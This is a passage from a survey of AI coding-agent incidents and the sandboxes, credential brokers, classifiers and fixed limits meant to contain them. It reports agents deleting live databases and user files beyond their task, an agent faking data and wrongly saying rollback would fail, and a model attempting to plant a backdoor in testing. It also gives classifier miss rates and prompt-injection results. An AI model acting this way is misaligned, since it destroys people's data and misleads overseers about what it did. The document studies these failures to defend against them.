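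The two sides also disagree about an earlier outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error". Both statements can be true if the second event affected only systems outside AWS.

### Mistaken targets in 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

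Two months later, a developer lost 48,218 working files when Claude Code cleaned up a test folder. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had asked Claude Code to apply repairs to copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten similar tasks had gone well, but in the eleventh, the test folder contained 614 links to folders of original files. During the cleanup, Claude Code followed the links and deleted the originals along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. It also damaged the local Git repository, destroying the saved copies and history needed to restore the files.

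### How incident databases count these cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152 and PocketOS as incident 1469. Its *Railway API* page lists that interface as implicated in the PocketOS case, so the database does not present the agent as the only cause. The OECD runs a similar monitor with AI-generated explanations. Its entry on the Replit deletion, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

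*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events from 2022 to 2026. It classes 92 of them as safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. These totals include physical systems and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Counting only generative AI systems that acted themselves leaves 38 such failures, 34 of them harmful. The registry codes the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a task the user had given it.

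Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents in which agents caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. They counted only cases in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, which excludes most of the attacks in the previous section and so raises the share of incidents without an attacker.

They also classified each incident by the cause closest to the agent's decision. The most common causes were a wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 of the 72), and unchecked authority, meaning a high-impact action without a limit or confirmation (21). In another ten, the agent went beyond the scope of its task, which they called goal overreach. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a model under evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute tried and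 failed to plant a backdoor in a real project.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues that users posted on GitHub about 13 AI coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. In one case that didn't involve deletion, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, which the developer discovered six months later through a $2,400 bill.

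Like the counts of attacks, these totals do not give a rate. Benchmarks can measure one, but they often include minor violations. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tests, but this figure does not show how often the changes caused harm.

### Shared conditions

| Case | What the agent could reach | Relevant rule in words | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
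| Replit | The live database | Make no changes during the freeze | Rollback was available, but the agent said it would fail |
| Kiro | A live AWS environment | None reported | The interruption lasted 13 hours |
| PocketOS | The hosting account, through a stray token | Run no destructive git commands unless asked | The customer's backups disappeared with the data, but Railway recovered it |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Original files, through folder links | Leave the originals alone | The agent had also damaged the local Git history |

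In each case, the agent had access to valuable data that it did not need to delete for its task. The surrounding system affected whether a deletion was permanent as much as the command did. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made on the website, but took effect immediately if it was made through the API. Backups helped only if they survived the deletion and the user knew about them.

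Three of the four agents also had a written rule that should have prevented the damage. A rule against deletion is little help if the agent does not realise that its next step will delete something. In the reconstructed Replit case, running the tests looks like a normal way to check a fix. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models and found that the agent never named the danger before acting, although it was evident from earlier output in 64 of them.

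Restating the rule in the user's message helped only a little. The researchers reran the incidents that each model had most often reproduced, in which harm normally occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. With the rule restated, harm still occurred in 67% to 80%. The comparison is rough because some incidents had no rule to restate.

### Human error or machine error?

Many people blame the users in such cases. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, describes how internet users blamed Crane for the PocketOS deletion, and Reddit users criticised the developer who lost 48,000 files for neglecting basic precautions. Amazon defended Kiro with a similar argument, that when a person grants too much access, the resulting damage is due to an error in setting permissions, whatever tool uses them.

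There is good evidence that the setup affects whether an assistant causes harm. In 48 reconstructions of incidents without an attacker, Wang and colleagues found that five current models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions when the suspected hazard was present, but in at most 1% when it was absent. Across all their reconstructions, including attacks, differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Removing the hazard would therefore probably help more than switching to another model.

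Some incidents blamed on AI may be human mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season, but Wang and colleagues note that the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

A full explanation of the PocketOS incident has to include the agent's choices as well as its permissions, because nobody asked it to delete a volume or to search other files for a token. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The incident databases cannot show whether they are more common, because they do not collect comparable mistakes by people.

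Incidents blamed on "user error" can also result from several people's decisions. Crane left a powerful token on a computer, but Railway had made it easy to create one without understanding its scope. Amazon's rules let an agent use an engineer's permissions without the usual second approval. The September deletion is harder to describe as a permissions error, because Claude Code needed to delete files to clean up the test folder. It mistakenly treated links as ordinary folders, although a barrier around the originals would still have saved them.

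The dispute over blame matters less for prevention, since technical restrictions on access can limit the damage from mistakes by both people and agents. Companies can also find such problems before they cause damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' permission prompts on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary and the deletions were authorised, so the company did not treat them as security incidents, but the same access could have destroyed data it needed.

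## Tests of measures that limit what an assistant can do

Most measures that limit coding agents follow ordinary security engineering by restricting access to files, networks, credentials or outside code. For example, an agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach. Researchers have tested the checks on single commands fairly thoroughly, but the support for several other measures comes from reasoning and past incidents.

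### Sandboxes

A sandbox for a coding agent has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's sandbox, in which the operating system enforces both limits, so they also cover any program the agent's command starts. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it reaches the internet through a proxy, a relay program that can refuse connections.

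Products differ widely in how much sandboxing they offer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, rates Codex and OpenHands as investing substantially in sandboxing. Claude Code's sandbox was optional in July 2026, and Mistral Vibe had none. Codex also keeps certain settings folders read-only even where the agent may otherwise write, which guards against the kind of flaw that let Copilot change its own permissions in 2025.

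Containers, the most common kind of sandbox, share the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose everything outside the container. Because a virtual machine has its own core, *Steerability via constraints* (2026) treats containers as the weaker boundary and uses them only for work that needs a graphics processor. Sandboxing need not slow programs much. *Sandlock* (2026), a lightweight design for Linux, adds about five milliseconds when a program starts.

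An agent's own precautions are a poor substitute for limits on what it can do. In one test in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), an agent tried out a suspicious tool on copies of the user's files in a temporary folder, but the tool could still reach the real project and left ten junk files there.

### Remote services and valid credentials

Sandboxing protects the machine but not remote services that the agent reaches with valid credentials, which is its main gap. Jha and colleagues call for a single security model that covers the host, the network and the agent's authority over such services, because researchers have mostly studied these separately. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company's computers carried out the deletion, so a sandbox on the developer's machine would have helped only by hiding the stray token or blocking the connection, and an agent that deploys software needs both a token and a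 connection.

A credential broker keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent runs in a virtual machine that holds only a placeholder. When the agent contacts an approved service, a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential. The proxy also removes the credential from the service's replies, because services sometimes repeat it. *Airlock* (2026) adds the credential only if the request also meets a policy that the user has set for that service.

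A broker prevents the theft of a key but not a harmful request made with it, so the key also needs narrow permissions, as the PocketOS case showed. Jha and colleagues recommend issuing a new, short-lived credential for each operation. This makes a stolen credential less useful but does not prevent a harmful request made while it is valid. Little evidence exists on how well brokers work in practice, and Jha and colleagues know of no benchmark that measures leaks of secrets under realistic conditions.

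### Terok: four measures combined

Vyskočil and colleagues designed Terok, an open-source environment from August 2026, to let agents work unattended without access to the developer's whole machine. They treat the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted.

| Part of Terok | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each task | Damage to the rest of the developer's machine | Damage inside the container, and flaws in the container software |
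| A firewall that blocks outgoing connections by default | Contact with servers that the user has not allowed | Misuse of allowed servers |
| A vault that adds credentials outside the container | Theft of keys by the agent or by malware | Harmful requests to services for which the vault supplies a key |
| A git gateway, which gives the agent its own copy of the repository | Direct changes to the shared repository | Malicious code that the user overlooks and forwards |

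In the invented attack described earlier, a stranger's bug report leads an agent to install a malicious package. In Terok, the installation script would run if the firewall allowed the package registry, but it would find no GitHub token to steal. If it tried to send other data to the stranger's server, the firewall would block the connection. The agent might also add the package to the project's dependencies. That change would wait in the gateway until the maintainer reviewed it, and the package would reach other developers if the maintainer forwarded it.

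With Terok, people therefore review finished work rather than single commands. Vyskočil and colleagues concede that checking this work is not trivial, especially if an agent hides something. The firewall also uses desktop notifications to request approval for unfamiliar connections, which could bring back some approval fatigue.

Terok does not protect against a compromised host or a dishonest model provider, which can see the code and could send the agent malicious commands. An optional mode uses small virtual machines for stronger isolation, but it is still experimental. The gateway does not yet carry issues and pull requests, so users must handle those another way. Vyskočil and colleagues argue for each safeguard but report no test of how well the safeguards together withstand attacks.

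### Allow-lists and fixed rules

An allow-list names what an agent may do or contact and blocks everything else. It is predictable, and hostile text cannot create exceptions to it. But a useful list for software development is long, and data could go to any site it permits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures along permitted network paths.

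People also write lists that allow too much. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule approving shell commands in advance. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as Python that allow nearly as much. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while its automated check is on.

Checking commands against rules offers limited protection. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a checker called CARE, which applies fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a language model. They used SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm such as a leaked password. CARE reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 15.0%, but also reduced the share completed safely from 57.4% to 47.9%.

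CARE helped even less on 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden in a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 71.6% ended in harm without any check and 69.6% with CARE. A command to clean up old build files, for example, looks the same whether the project's script deletes only those files or also the source code.

### Classifiers that replace permission prompts

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous. According to Anthropic, the agent may read files and edit the project without a check, while shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read, so neither can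 influence it directly.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, and a project's settings cannot switch it on.

Published rates of missed dangers for this classifier range from 5.7% to 81%, depending mostly on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate, from a test that gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests.

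| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

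Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by its agents. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise it to overwrite the history.

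Ji and colleagues focused on this weakness. In one group of tasks, the user asked Claude Code to cancel an old job on a shared computer that also ran other people's jobs with similar names. Of 142 actions that affected something the user had not authorised, auto mode allowed 115. More than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not examine, but it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues caution that their rate is not comparable with the 17%, because they designed the tasks to be hard. They also tested an early version, in spring 2026.

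Auto mode does much better when compared with inattentive people. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. A developer who reads every request carefully might still do better than the classifier, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

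Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts with 72 prompt injection attacks. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already just 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent and the result is weak evidence of its effectiveness. The same evaluation found a clearer effect for a rival product, Codex, whose automatic reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so a determined attacker might do better against either product.

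### Running a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues propose approving commands based on what they do. Their system, CAPER, saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command in the original without network access and records the effects. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, the system restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

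In one test, a user asked for a routine database update, but the update script also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and CAPER blocked the command, which auto mode had allowed. The agent then made a backup and completed the update safely.

CAPER reduced harm to 6.7% on SABER and to 7.8% on the tasks with hidden harm. Each hidden-harm task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command, and CAPER blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of them because it could not distinguish them from the harmful ones, so more caution alone would not have solved the problem.

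Wu and colleagues ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, and harm on the hidden tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They used non-Anthropic models for both the agent and the classifier, so the 62.7% is a result for auto mode's design, not for the product as Anthropic ships it.

CAPER depends on being able to undo what the agent does. It can restore files in a container, but it cannot recall a message or restore a deleted remote database, so the trial run has no network access. It has not been tested against attackers who know about it. With YoloFS, an alternative that shows the agent its changes after each command, 21.2% of SABER tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with no check. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that had already left the machine.

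### Extensions, new releases and build pipelines

Pinning an extension to a reviewed version protects users from later malicious updates only if the agent verifies what it has installed, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed. Some tools also check digital signatures, and *AgentKernel* (2026) mentions a sandbox called nono that can verify signed instruction files. A signature can show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are safe. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend combining signed, versioned tool descriptions with checks on what an extension does while it runs. Gumbley and Ryan recommend logging the agent's file changes, dependency changes and calls to MCP servers, which will not stop an attack but may reveal one. Neither group reports how many attacks its recommendation would prevent.

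Past incidents suggest that a short waiting period before installing new releases can help. The malicious Nx versions were gone within hours, and Cline replaced its unauthorised release after about eight hours, so a one-day delay would have kept out both. The altered Amazon Q extension stayed up for two days and would have required a longer delay. But these cases are public because somebody noticed them quickly, so they are weak evidence about malware that stays hidden for months. Slopsquatting is harder to stop this way, since an attacker can register a name and wait.

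The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, which is the opposite of the problem with YUL. If everyone waited, detection would depend on automated scanners and researchers instead of early users. Nobody appears to have compared different waiting periods in a controlled test with coding agents.

The attack on Cline is a strong argument for separating permissions in build pipelines. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers should not share credentials, or even stored files, with the process that publishes releases. It may need permission to add a label or a comment, but it rarely needs to run arbitrary commands. With these limits, a stranger could still mislead the agent, but the worst result might be a wrong label.

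Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent with permission to fix a failing test should not automatically have permission to edit the pipeline. Other possible limits are human approval for pipeline changes and a fixed set of security rules that every change must satisfy. Jha and colleagues also say that existing benchmarks do not represent realistic pipeline changes well enough to show how often agents introduce problems in pipelines.

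### Official controls and their cost

Much official guidance on limiting access is older than coding agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, last revised in 2020. Its controls for least privilege, network boundaries and program isolation apply to an agent as they do to any other software.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such controls hinder agents. They ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions drawn from the NIST catalogue. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to certain folders and could contact only their model provider and 205 approved internet domains.

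In all twelve combinations, the success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most, because agents can often get past an obstacle by doing extra work, such as building a missing tool from its source code.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, since seven tasks required something that the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the limits on files and network added little. Most of this drop came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). A company could use this pattern to predict which work a policy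 will disrupt and prepare the necessary tools in advance.

Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the controls, so their experiment provides no evidence that the controls stop attacks. They also do not claim that their settings comply with the NIST catalogue. The evidence that the official advice protects systems therefore comes mainly from decades of use with other software.

### Better judgement or fixed limits?

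Developers of coding agents disagree about how far to rely on a model's judgement. Those who favour relying on it argue that fixed permissions cannot distinguish a deletion the user wants from a disastrous one. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring. It argues that a classifier can be useful without being flawless, since many of the company's users would otherwise run agents with no checks at all.

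The case for fixed limits is that a model can be wrong or deceived. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Vyskočil and colleagues object to using one model to supervise another because an attacker who can trick one agent may also be able to trick two. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, although many of the harmful actions happen at points where fixed rules could apply.

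The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests, and disagree mostly about what to do when a limit would interfere with useful work. InfoQ reports that Anthropic, which made a classifier the default, also argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment.

The choice between a classifier and fixed limits should depend on whether the harm is reversible and whether anyone is likely to attack. In a project with good backups, a classifier that catches most ordinary mistakes may be enough. An attacker can keep trying until the classifier makes a mistake, but retrying does not help if the assistant lacks the permission the attack needs. The evidence therefore favours fixed limits on access to production databases and the keys used to publish software, even if they make the assistant somewhat less useful.

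Fixed limits still require someone to decide what each task needs. Many developers will grant too much access if they have to do this by hand, as the broad rules in Claude Code show. If a model decides instead, the limits again depend on a model's judgement, although the model could decide before the agent reads any hostile text.
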